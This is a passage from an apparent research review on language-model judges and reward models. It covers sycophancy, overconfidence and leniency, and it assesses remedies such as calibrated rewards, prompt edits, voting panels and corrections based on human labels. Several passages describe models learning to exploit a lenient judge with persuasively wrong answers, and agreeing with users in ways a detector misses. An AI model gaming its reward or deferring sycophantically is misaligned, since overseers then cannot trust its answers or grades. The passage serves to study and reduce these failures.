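The largest increases came from the example conversations. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Amplification may still matter, because all three developers used DPO or a similar method, whereas Shapira and colleagues studied training against a separate reward model. The example conversations can also carry the effects of earlier preference training if another assistant wrote them.

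Some of the disagreement about causes may come from how researchers measure sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting changed answers fails to separate how much a user's opinion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose the opinion divides a model's odds of being right by 5. A model that was 90% sure drops to 64% and keeps its answer, while one that was 80% sure drops to 44% and changes it. The second model looks more sycophantic, although both models' odds fell by the same factor. The paper finds that the later stages of training mainly change how firmly a model holds its answer.

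The evidence that preference training causes overconfidence is also mixed. Leng and colleagues cite earlier findings, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, that models become overconfident after this training, possibly because it concentrates their token probabilities on fewer answers. In their own comparison, models stated high confidence more often after preference training. But the two models they trained themselves already had average calibration errors of about 40 points, and ordinary preference training changed these by 2 points or less.

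Rewards and benchmarks that count only right answers are another likely cause, because they favour a guess over "I don't know". A model loses no reward by claiming to be certain, so it has no incentive to report its doubts. This can happen even if raters don't prefer confident answers.

### When a judge supplies the reward

Replacing human raters with a model judge might avoid the raters' biases, and Shapira and colleagues think their results support this approach. But the judge has its own biases, and its instructions can add more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant grading criteria could teach sycophancy. From 3,602 values that assistants express in conversation, they selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with rubrics that emphasized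 these values, and compared the results with those from rubrics that suppressed them.

The rubrics that emphasized the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. This shows that a judge's criteria can make a model more sycophantic, but the effect was small even though the researchers chose the values to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment used a single model with 3 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a leading model trained for much longer.

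A model can also learn to exploit a judge's leniency. Suppose a judge passes 96% of right answers, 75% of plainly wrong ones and 95% of wrong ones that are written persuasively. The table applies the formula from Shapira and colleagues, with the judge's pass rate as the reward and β = 10.

| Type of answer | Judge passes | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 96% | 20% | 53% |
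| Plainly wrong | 75% | 70% | 23% |
| Persuasively wrong | 95% | 10% | 24% |

Training makes this model much more accurate, but it also more than doubles the share of persuasive errors. The judge itself does not change, but its true negative rate falls from 22.5% to about 15% because the remaining errors are harder for it to catch. The model's pass rate rises from 81% to 91%, well above its real accuracy of 53%. A developer who checked the judge before training would therefore have to check it again on the trained model's answers.

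The trained model, or one built from it, may then judge other models, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the safety tests of Mythos 5.1. If a model that learned to write confident, agreeable answers also rewards them when judging, its errors will enter the next model's training.

Experiments directly support only parts of this loop. In controlled comparisons, reward models and judges score answers higher for agreement or confidence, and training a model on their scores can change its behaviour. It is an inference that the trained model then becomes a more biased judge, and that the bias grows with each generation. The bias could also shrink, since better models make fewer grading mistakes and developers can add human labels and tasks with checkable answers to the training.

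### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward can include a proper scoring rule, so that a model earns most by reporting its true chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses this approach. With the Brier score, the reward is

correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 30% confidence, it earns 0.09 on average. If it states 95%, it loses about 0.33. A reward for correctness alone would give it 0.30 in both cases.

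When a reward gives equal weight to correctness and calibration, the scoring rule used for calibration affects whether a model earns more by giving its best answer. With the Brier score, a model that reports its true confidence earns an average reward equal to the square of its chance of being right, so the reward always rises with that chance. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes uncertainty more heavily. Under it, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

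*Beyond Binary Rewards* demonstrated this failure in a toy task. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, so it had perfect calibration but zero accuracy. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 2 points. Its Brier score of 0.22 was hardly better than the 0.226 it would have had by stating 34.4% confidence every time, which means it had learned how often it was right but little about which answers were right.

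Developers could train a judge with the same reward, giving 1 for a verdict that matches the reference label and 0 for one that doesn't. This training would need reference labels throughout, and they are scarce for the essays and reports that judges most often grade.

Leng and colleagues tried to improve calibration without such labels. In one method, they retrained the reward model on replies that people had already compared, adding a high and a low confidence score to each. The reward model learned to score the winning reply higher when it came with high confidence and the losing reply higher when it came with low confidence. Their other method adjusts the reward model's scores without retraining it. A reply that scores above a running average gets a higher reward if it states high confidence, and one that scores below the average gets a higher reward if it states low confidence.

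The table averages the published calibration errors across six sets of questions, which the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: error | Mistral 7B: error |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 43 | 40 |
| Ordinary reward | 41 | 40 |
| Retrained reward model | 37 | 33 |
| Adjusted reward | 33 | 35 |

Both methods lowered the error with little change in accuracy, but the models remained badly calibrated. The average AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, stayed between 0.52 and 0.56 for all the models in the table. The training mostly lowered confidence on right and wrong answers alike, so it would not help a developer decide which verdicts to check.

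A version of the method for DPO worked better. With Mistral, it reduced the average error from 40 points to 26 and raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.61. Further training on the same pairs without the confidence scores reduced the error to 32, so about half of the improvement in calibration came from more training. That extra training did not improve the AUROC, which was 0.54 afterward.

These methods also depend on how the reward model scores quality. They teach a model to be confident in replies that score well, so if persuasive errors score well, the model will learn to be confident in them too.

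### Separating the user's opinion from the right answer

Sharma and colleagues list training on synthetic data among the remedies for sycophancy. Typically, the examples include user opinions that do not predict the right answer. For a judge, a developer could include each answer twice, once with "I think this one is right" and once with "I think this one is wrong", and use the same reference label both times. Following the opinion would then not help the judge predict the label.

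A judge trained this way might also ignore useful objections, so the training examples would need to include some well-reasoned objections, with labels that reward the judge for accepting them.

Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a model agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that prevents preference training from increasing this agreement. In the simple case described earlier, where raters preferred agreement 56% of the time, the penalty equals the reward gap of 0.24. The model that agreed with 20% of false claims before training would still agree with 20% afterwards, rather than 74%.

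They did not test this exact penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy. The minimal penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what is already there, which was most of the sycophancy in the three models from *Don't Blame The Preferences*. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training. If a judge detects agreement, the model may learn to agree in ways the judge misses, such as emphasizing only the facts that support the user.

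Developers can also change the ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of raters and balancing valid and invalid claims in the data, so that models don't learn that agreeing generally earns a reward. Their comparison of three collections supports this, because raters in Community Alignment showed almost no overall preference for agreement. But they did not train models on the different collections, so the benefit for the finished model is still a prediction.

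### Training judges on verdicts that can be checked

A developer could train the judge directly on grading instead of repairing a chat model's habits. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs with automatic tests provide many answers whose correctness is certain. The judge grades these answers and earns a reward for each correct verdict. This should reduce leniency more directly than the other remedies, because the judge misses the reward whether it passes a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

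If nearly all of the training answers are good, the reward favours a lenient judge. A balanced mix of good and bad answers removes that incentive. Training can also make a judge too strict. AceMath-7B-RM, for example, rejects many correct mathematics answers.

Training a judge to give correct verdicts on neutral prompts would not necessarily make it less sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 82% of the time after preference training, and 94% after a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This was one model answering questions rather than grading, but it shows that rewarding correct answers does not reliably remove agreement with users. A judge probably needs to be trained on prompts that contain opinions to learn to resist them.

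The approach is also easiest to use when a program can check the answers, but in those cases a developer may not need a judge at all. The value of such training therefore depends on whether a judge that becomes stricter when grading mathematics also becomes better at grading legal documents or research reports.

### Do improvements in conversation carry over to grading?

Most of the remedies above were designed for models that answer questions or talk to users, and there is reason to doubt that the gains will carry over to judges. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Grading another model's answer is quite different from replying to a user, so a model could learn to correct people politely in conversation and still defer to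 an expert's note when it grades.

In its research on misaligned behaviour, Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas that resembled one of its tests. The model then did better on that test, but not on separate automated audits. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, carried over further. Alignment training can therefore improve behaviour in situations unlike those in the training data, and training a judge on explanations of why it should be impartial might work better than training it on examples of impartial grading. However, neither experiment measured how models grade other models' outputs.

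Anthropic also warns that training a model on cases like those in a test makes the test less useful, because the score improves even if the underlying problem remains. If a developer trains a judge to resist false notes from experts, a good result on more such notes proves little. A better test would use kinds of pressure that the training left out, such as labelling one speaker "Me" or challenging a verdict several times, and compare the judge's results before and after training. It should also include some correct objections, because a judge that never changes its verdict would pass a test with only false ones.

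## Changing the prompt, the format and the number of judges

Developers who use another company's model as a judge usually can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt, the answer format and the number of judges that vote.

### Leaving out names, opinions and old scores

The most direct remedy for sycophancy is to delete opinions, authors' names and earlier grades from the prompt, because a judge can't defer to what it isn't shown.

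It is easy to leave earlier grades in a judge's prompt by accident, because many automated systems grade a draft, have a model revise it and then grade it again. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt included a note that the text was a revision, along with its previous score, which was really a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings with this note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings fell by an average of 0.7 points, and it passed 22 percentage points fewer texts. GPT-4.1's ratings fell by an average of 0.4 points, and it passed 14 percentage points fewer. The effect was close to zero for two of the three Llama judges.

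An author's name can also reach the judge through a filename. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, under filenames such as "Document_from_Claude". Popov had written all four without AI. The average effects were at most 0.3 points, but on a single document the filename moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.85 points. Sonnet rated an exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival model, but rated a book excerpt 0.56 points lower. Deleting the name is much easier than correcting the ratings, because the direction of the bias changes from document to document and a developer can't just subtract a constant.

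Hiding the author may also reduce a judge's favouritism toward its own work. Chae and colleagues also had their ten judges rate the sets of story ingredients without labels. Seven judges gave their own sets higher ratings on average, but some models had chosen better sets, which most judges preferred. The favouritism disappeared once the researchers accounted for this and excluded two judges that rated nearly everything alike. However, the sets consisted of ready-made sentences, whereas an ordinary answer is in the model's own prose, which has a recognisable style even without the author's name.

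Some source labels have little effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), attributing a statement to "a person" or to a language model changed other models' agreement with it by less than 1%, compared with giving no source. Removing such a label is very easy but barely changes the models' judgments.

Removing a reviewer's opinion can leave out something the reviewer noticed and the judge would miss. One compromise is to ask the judge to check the reviewer's claim. Brown and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported many more errors when a note told it that they were present than when it was asked to check for them. "The agent skipped the last step" could become "Check whether the agent completed the last step", which passes on the reviewer's observation without the verdict. This should reduce deference to the reviewer, though the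 experiment did not measure whether the rewording makes the judge's verdicts more accurate.

None of these deletions makes a judge less lenient, better calibrated or less drawn to confident writing.

### Telling the judge to ignore them

If an earlier verdict has to stay in the prompt, for instance because it appears in a log that the judge needs to read, the developer can tell the judge to disregard it. Brown and colleagues tested four defences of this general kind with Sonnet 4.6. The last column of the table is calculated from their rates, assuming that the judge starts with 75 right verdicts out of 100 and that a note contradicts every verdict, as in their experiment.

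| Defence | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Net change in right verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6.0 |
| One-line instruction not to defer | 5% | 12% | −0.8 |
| Checklist that demands evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% | −7.3 |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% | −2.8 |
| Second pass that reviews "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% | −4.8 |

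The one-line instruction worked best, but deleting the notes would have done slightly better because the verdicts would not have changed. The checklist was worse than no defence because it blocked many corrections and few errors. Brown and colleagues warn that they wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it would probably work less well against an unexpected one. With a well-informed reviewer, who mostly objects to wrong verdicts, the second pass would be the better choice because it kept nearly all the corrections.

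A warning's effect also depends on the task. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort 441 business messages into three compliance categories and compared its answers with human labels. The messages came from a company's real system, whose original classifier had labeled about half of them correctly. In one condition, the prompt included a wrong label presented as an earlier verdict. The table combines the study's two groups of messages.

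| Prompt | Right without the earlier label | Right with the wrong label | Verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 215 (49%) | 175 (40%) | 40 |
| Judge each criterion separately | 231 (52%) | 187 (42%) | 44 |
| Warning to disregard earlier verdicts | 229 (52%) | 213 (48%) | 16 |

The warning prevented more than half of the loss. But when GPT-4.1 rated one summary on a scale, the misleading score lowered its ratings by 0.43 points with the plain prompt and 0.46 with the warning. Judging each criterion separately increased the drop to 0.63. Developers therefore have to test a warning on the task at hand, and deleting the earlier verdict is safer where possible.

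### Putting both sides of a dispute in a new session

When someone objects to a verdict, the developer can open a new session instead of replying in the old one. In the new prompt, the developer includes the question, the answer, and the cases for passing and failing it, without saying which case came from the judge and which from a person. This should reduce deference to the objector, since Kim and Khashabi found that models accepted the same argument less often when it was shown side by side with the opposing one than when it came as a user's reply.

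Their models defended answers to questions, not grades, so using the format for disputed verdicts is an extrapolation. Even with this format, a judge may favour whichever case comes first, which the developer can check by running the prompt in both orders. A well-written argument for the wrong side can also still persuade the judge.

### Explicit criteria

Stating exactly what earns a pass should help most when a judge notices a fault but considers the answer good enough. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, detailed instructions made the judging errors lean less towards leniency but hardly reduced their number. Vague criteria such as clarity and fluency can do harm by giving the judge more reasons to reward a confident tone.

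The trade-off was similar for the compliance messages. When GPT-4.1 judged each criterion separately, with no earlier label in the prompt, it corrected 34 more of the original classifier's mistakes but agreed with 18 fewer of its right answers. This net gain of 16 correct verdicts depends on how often the classifier was right. If it had been right 90% of the time, the same rates of correction and agreement would have made this longer prompt less accurate overall.

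Another approach is to have the judge record facts and leave the overall verdict to a program. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), the judge is instructed to record only what the assistant committed to at the start of the conversation and at a later turn, without deciding whether a reply is sycophantic. The researchers then calculate the rates from these records. This is a sensible precaution because it gives the judge less room to apply a lenient standard, but it is not a proven remedy, and it can't correct facts that the judge records wrongly.

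### Permission to answer "cannot tell"

Developers commonly let a judge decline to give a verdict because they expect it to guess otherwise. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 cases. If allowed to decline, it skips 20 cases, half of which it would have got right. It is right on 70 of the remaining 80, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5% even though it gives ten fewer right verdicts. If it had declined 20 cases at random, its accuracy would have stayed at 80%. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) therefore reports two numbers for such a judge, the share of cases it decides and its error rate on those cases.

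The same paper cites research in which large models tended to give wrong answers instead of declining to answer when the supplied text was insufficient. Models can also decline for no good reason. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) compared models' answers to logic, science and medical questions with and without an "Unknown" option. When the option was available, the models chose it often and their accuracy fell. Replacing "Unknown" with a synonym or a random word produced the same behaviour, so the extra option itself seems to have triggered it.

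There is some evidence that judges decline for good reason. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, most of the language models' refusals came from one set of dialogues, and nearly all of those concerned whether a chatbot had recovered from an error, a criterion that may not apply if the chatbot made no error. Jev, the model that returns probabilities, gave a higher probability to "not applicable" for dialogues where more human annotators had chosen that answer. But refusals also shrink the sample, and Jev's accuracy on these dialogues was based on 208 ratings instead of 225. If two judges decline different cases, their accuracy is measured on different sets of cases.

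A "cannot tell" option is therefore most useful when evidence is missing, such as when the judge can't open a file. It is unlikely to make a judge less lenient, because a judge that overlooks an error has no reason to choose that option.

### Why majority voting can fail

Developers also use several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents an auditing tool that offers a consensus of several judges as a way to reduce bias. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

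Voting makes errors more common when most judges are wrong. Suppose 14 independent judges each reject 25% of bad outputs, and an output needs eight votes to pass. The panel would reject only about 4% of the bad outputs.

Judges' errors are also correlated, which weakens the case for panels even on balanced tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compared its panel with the best single judge on three tests of whether one statement follows from others or best explains them.

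| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Giving more weight to more accurate judges hardly helped, and more sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. The comparison with the best single judge slightly favors that judge, since a developer needs labels to identify it.

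Judges from different companies still tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 93% of general comparisons, one percentage point above their average individual accuracy. On a set of safety comparisons, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, below the individual average of 71%.

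Strong and weak judges tended to fail on different items, so mixing them made the panel's errors more independent. On the general comparisons, adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel was also more accurate than the six alone, by 1.5 percentage points on the general comparisons and 4 points on the safety comparisons. But on the general comparisons it was still less accurate than the three leading judges from different companies.

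### Letting a minority reject

Jain and colleagues addressed leniency by changing the voting rule. Under their *minority veto*, four "invalid" votes out of 14 are enough to reject a comment. Experts had checked comments from six models. Jain and colleagues measured each method by its largest error in estimating the share of valid comments for any one of these models.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
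| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, repaired data | 4.8 points |
| Minority veto, repaired data | 2.8 points |

The repairs mattered because, under majority voting, a comment needed eight "valid" votes, so a missing verdict counted against it. Before the repairs, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because a judge had misquoted the comment or broken the required format. The researchers recovered many of them by matching misspelled labels and slightly altered quotations, which left 3.5% missing. The missing verdicts made little difference to the veto, which counts only explicit "invalid" votes.

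The veto is much better at estimating a model's score than at finding its mistakes. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and passed 95.5% of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 comments, of which 75 are invalid, it would reject about 23 invalid comments and 42 valid ones. The estimated share of valid comments would be 93.5%, close to the true 92.5%, because the 42 valid comments it rejects nearly offset the 52 invalid ones it passes. But almost two thirds of the rejected comments would be valid, so the veto would be a poor way to filter the comments students see.

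Requiring fewer votes to reject a comment would catch more errors but also reject more valid comments. Even if one vote were enough, the panel would miss more than a quarter of the invalid comments, because all 14 judges passed them. It could also reject up to 42% of the valid comments, since only about 58% got a correct verdict from every judge.

Choosing the threshold requires human labels. Jain and colleagues picked a threshold of four because it gave the lowest error on the models they had labels for, so the error on a new task could well be larger than 2.8 points. The best rule also differs between tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used 100 labelled examples from each of eight factual tests to choose among four voting rules, and chose the plain majority every time.

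### Having one model read the others' reasons

Taking a vote discards the judges' reasons, although one judge may have found an error that the others missed. Tian and colleagues therefore gave one model the question, both answers and the other judges' verdicts, confidence scores and explanations, and asked it to make the final choice. They instructed it to give more weight to the quality of the explanations than to the confidence scores. They tried 12 models in this role on JudgeBench. The table shows five of them, with calibration error in percentage points.

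| Final judge | Accuracy: alone | Accuracy: reading the others | Error: alone | Error: reading the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 86.3% | 11.8 | 6.4 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 84.9% | 16.0 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.7% | 83.1% | 32.7 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 68.6% | 12.1 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 49.7% | 39.3 | 44.1 |
| Majority vote | – | 80.0% | – | 10.8 |

Qwen3 overruled the majority on 46 of the 350 pairs and was right on 34 of them, which suggests that it made good use of the explanations. GPT-4o overruled the majority on 118 pairs and was wrong on 112 of them. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the best judges alone but did worse in this role, so a judge's own accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will combine verdicts.

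Only four of the 12 models beat the majority vote, and a developer would need labels to know which ones. Having DeepSeek-R1 vote ten times by itself is cheaper, and it was right on only three fewer pairs than Qwen3 was in this role.

### Does exchanging reasons make judges conform?

A model that reads other judges' verdicts sees the kind of cue that developers otherwise try to remove. If the first judges are wrong, the last one may agree with them.

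*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of sharing reasons. In the first, a judge gave a verdict and could revise it over three rounds of debate with a critic told to favour a different verdict. The researchers then tested whether irrelevant changes to the prompt, including a claim that most people preferred one of the answers, altered the outcome. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept its verdict despite this claim 73% of the time before the debate and 64–72% after one round, depending on the critic. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, the figure fell from 77% to 59–75%. With most critics, two more rounds recovered little of the loss.

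In the second arrangement, several judges reached their verdicts separately and a final judge read them. The biases were about as strong as in a single judge when the final judge picked one of these verdicts, but weaker when it wrote its own.

The debates show that discussion can make verdicts less stable, but they are weaker evidence that judges conform to one another. A critic told to disagree causes some changes itself, and the test did not separate these from the effect of the irrelevant cue. In the test by Tian and colleagues, GPT-4o wrongly departed from the majority 112 times, which is the opposite of conformity. It is still prudent to collect all the verdicts before any judge sees another's, because a debate can spread one judge's mistake to others, although collecting them separately does not remove errors the judges already share.

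### Revising a prompt

Suppose a developer writes this prompt to grade the claim about Everest:

> You are an expert grader. Here is an answer from our new model (file: answer_from_Claude.txt). The last version scored 9 out of 10, and we expect this one to pass.
>
> Question: At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest?
>
> Answer: "At 100 °C, as it does everywhere."
>
> Reply "valid" or "invalid", give your confidence from 0 to 100, and then explain. Example: [a good answer, graded "valid"]

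Each change in the next table targets a particular fault. "Measured" means at least one experiment supports the change, though the experiment often used a different task.

| Change | Fault it targets | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the filename and "our new model" | Bias for or against an author | Measured |
| Delete the earlier score | Drift toward an old grade | Measured |
| Delete "we expect this one to pass" | Sycophancy | Measured |
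| Add the correct answer | Leniency toward errors the judge can't find | Measured |
| Define a pass | Leniency from a vague standard | Measured, with mixed results |
| Say that tone doesn't count | Preference for confident wording | Customary |
| Ask for the facts before the verdict | Deciding first and justifying afterwards | Customary |
| Show one pass and one fail as examples | Leniency learned from examples | Measured |
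| Allow "cannot tell" for missing text | Guessing without evidence | Customary |

The revised prompt reads:

> Question: At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest?
>
> Correct answer: about 70 °C.
>
> Answer to grade: "At 100 °C, as it does everywhere."
>
> First, write down the temperature that the answer gives. Then return PASS if it is within 5 °C of the correct answer and FAIL if it is not or if the answer gives no temperature. Ignore how confident the answer sounds. Return CANNOT TELL only if part of the answer is missing or unreadable. Finally, give the probability from 0 to 100 that your verdict is right.
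>
> Examples: [one answer that passes and one that fails, each with its verdict]

If the judge's confidence turns out to be too high on labelled examples, the developer can add a warning like Hsiao's.

The changes might also interact, so the developer should run both prompts on the same labelled answers and compare the true positive and true negative rates. A lower pass rate alone wouldn't show an improvement, because the new prompt might reject more good answers. In this example, including the correct answer in the prompt probably helps more than all the other changes, since it reduces the task to comparing two numbers. It is also the hardest change to make when the judge is grading an essay or a research report, which may have no single correct answer.

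## Correcting scores with human labels and sending doubtful cases to people

A better prompt reduces a judge's errors but doesn't eliminate them. A developer who has human labels for a sample of the answers can deal with the remaining errors in two ways. If only a model's overall score matters, the developer can estimate how far the judge's errors have shifted that score and correct it. If individual verdicts matter, as when a judge decides which posts to block, the developer can accept the verdicts that are probably right and send the rest to people.

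### Working backwards from the pass rate

Solving the pass-rate formula for the model's true quality, in terms of the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), gives

true quality = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to judges. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% passes 87.6% of a model's answers. The corrected estimate of the model's true quality is then 0.126 / 0.21, or 60%.

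Dividing by 0.21 also magnifies errors, so if the observed pass rate is off by 1 point, the corrected quality is off by 4.8 points. An error in the judge's measured rates can change the result even more. If the TNR of 25% was measured on only 20 bad answers, of which the judge rejected 5, the real TNR could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. At 47%, the corrected quality would be 80%, and at 11% it would be below zero, which is impossible. Twenty bad answers are therefore far too few to correct this judge's scores.

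### How many labels a correction needs

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also shows how to calculate a confidence interval for the corrected score. Leaving out its adjustments for small samples, the variance is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *q*)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*b* + *q*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*g*] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

where *p* is the observed pass rate, *n* the number of answers the judge graded, *q* the corrected quality, and *b* and *g* the numbers of bad and good answers that people labelled. Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only with more labels.

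The intervals are reliable but wide. When GPT-4.1-mini estimated how often six models won comparisons on Chatbot Arena, the 95% intervals contained the true figure in 95–99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labels bring the width below 10 points. The judge there passes 30% of answers and has a true negative rate of 70%, so the corrected quality is zero and the interval is cut off below zero. With the same judge, a model that is right half the time would need about 640 labels to reach that width.

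A developer with that many labels could use them to estimate the model's quality and ignore the judge, or could measure how much the judge's pass rate differs from people's on the labelled answers and subtract the difference from its pass rate on all the answers. The next table compares the methods for a model that is right 80% of the time, with 5,000 verdicts and 200 labels on a random sample of its answers. The margins come from the standard variance formulas. With the 200 labels alone, the margin would be ±5.5 points.

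| Judge | Inverted formula | Subtracting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| TPR 96%, TNR 25% | ±17.6 points | ±5.7 points |
| TPR 95%, TNR 70% | ±6.2 points | ±4.5 points |
| TPR 95%, TNR 90% | ±4.1 points | ±3.6 points |

With the very lenient judge, both corrections are less precise than the human labels alone. The inverted formula is more precise than the labels only with the best judge. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, if a judge's TPR and TNR are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the inverted formula to be able to beat human grading on precision. At 90%, the formula does so only for models that are right between 17% and 83% of the time. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons.

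The advantage of the inverted formula is that the labels can come from a model that is better or worse than the one being graded. Suppose people labelled answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, and the lenient judge passed 91.8% of them, which is 11.8 points too many. Subtracting 11.8 points from another model's pass rate of 87.6% gives 75.8%, but that model is right only 60% of the time, which is the figure the inverted formula gives. The inverted formula therefore suits a developer who reuses old labels, while one who has new labels for the model being graded will usually do better by subtracting the difference.

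Correction can also damage a ranking that was already right. The same paper tested whether judges put the six Chatbot Arena models in exactly the order that people did. Over 100 trials, correction raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 0% to 37% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 86% to 46%. With four times as many labels, correction helped GPT-4.1 as well, raising its success rate from 61% to 75%. (The uncorrected figure changed because more labelling left fewer answers for the test.)

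### Correcting many judges together

Jain and colleagues applied the pass-rate formula to all their judges and models at once. Their 14 judges each graded 14 models, which produced 196 pass rates. There are 42 unknowns: one quality for each model and two rates for each judge. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the pass rates, but it penalizes departures from the values that people measured, most heavily for the TNR.

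Without human labels, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 points, because the search found values that reproduced the judges' leniency. Labels for one model reduced the error to about that of the best voting rule, and labels for five reduced it to 1.2 points.

Jain and colleagues describe the 1.2 points as a maximum error, but they averaged it over every choice of labelled models. People had labelled only six models, so when the method used five, only one was left to test it on. The figure is therefore an average of six errors, and the worst could be larger. The task was also easier because five of the six models had nearly the same quality, between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that each model was as good as the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The method roughly halves that error, which is useful, but labelling five of the models took about 200 person-hours.

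### When the error rates do not carry over

Both the inverted formula and Jain and colleagues' method assume that the judge's TPR and TNR are the same on the labelled answers as on the answers of the model being graded. This assumption often fails because judges catch some models' mistakes more easily than others'. Suppose the lenient judge catches 25% of errors in the labelled answers but only 15% of a new model's errors. If the new model is right 60% of the time, the judge passes 91.6% of its answers, and the formula estimates that the model is right 79% of the time.

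Separate corrections can help if the developer knows what makes some errors harder to catch. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests measuring the judge's rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score and then averaging. *Skewed Score*, from AISI, uses a single statistical model to estimate how a grader's scores vary with an answer's length or the model that wrote it, and how uncertain each effect is. Both approaches still need enough labels in each group to measure that group's rates. It is safest to label some answers from every model being compared.

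### Accepting only confident verdicts

Correcting a score doesn't improve individual verdicts. A developer may know that a judge passes 75% of bad answers without knowing which ones. *Selective judging* addresses this by accepting verdicts above a confidence threshold and sending the others to a stronger judge or a person.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to choose the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a target rate. They start with the highest threshold and lower it in steps, checking the accepted verdicts against about 500 human labels. At each step they calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, and stop before this limit exceeds what the target allows.

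Suppose the developer wants at most 10% disagreement. At a threshold of 95% confidence, the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 200 accepted verdicts, or 6%. The upper limit is about 9%, so this threshold is acceptable. At 90% confidence, the judge disagrees on 24 of 300, or 8%, but the upper limit is slightly above 10%, so the developer keeps the threshold at 95%. With this safety margin, the method should meet its target in at least 90% of trials.

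Jung and colleagues also changed how they measured the judge's confidence. They had the judge simulate five people, each time showing it a few examples of one person's past preferences and asking for a verdict. Confidence is the token probability of the chosen answer, averaged over the five, so it falls when the simulated people disagree. For GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, this cut the calibration error from 22 points to 10.

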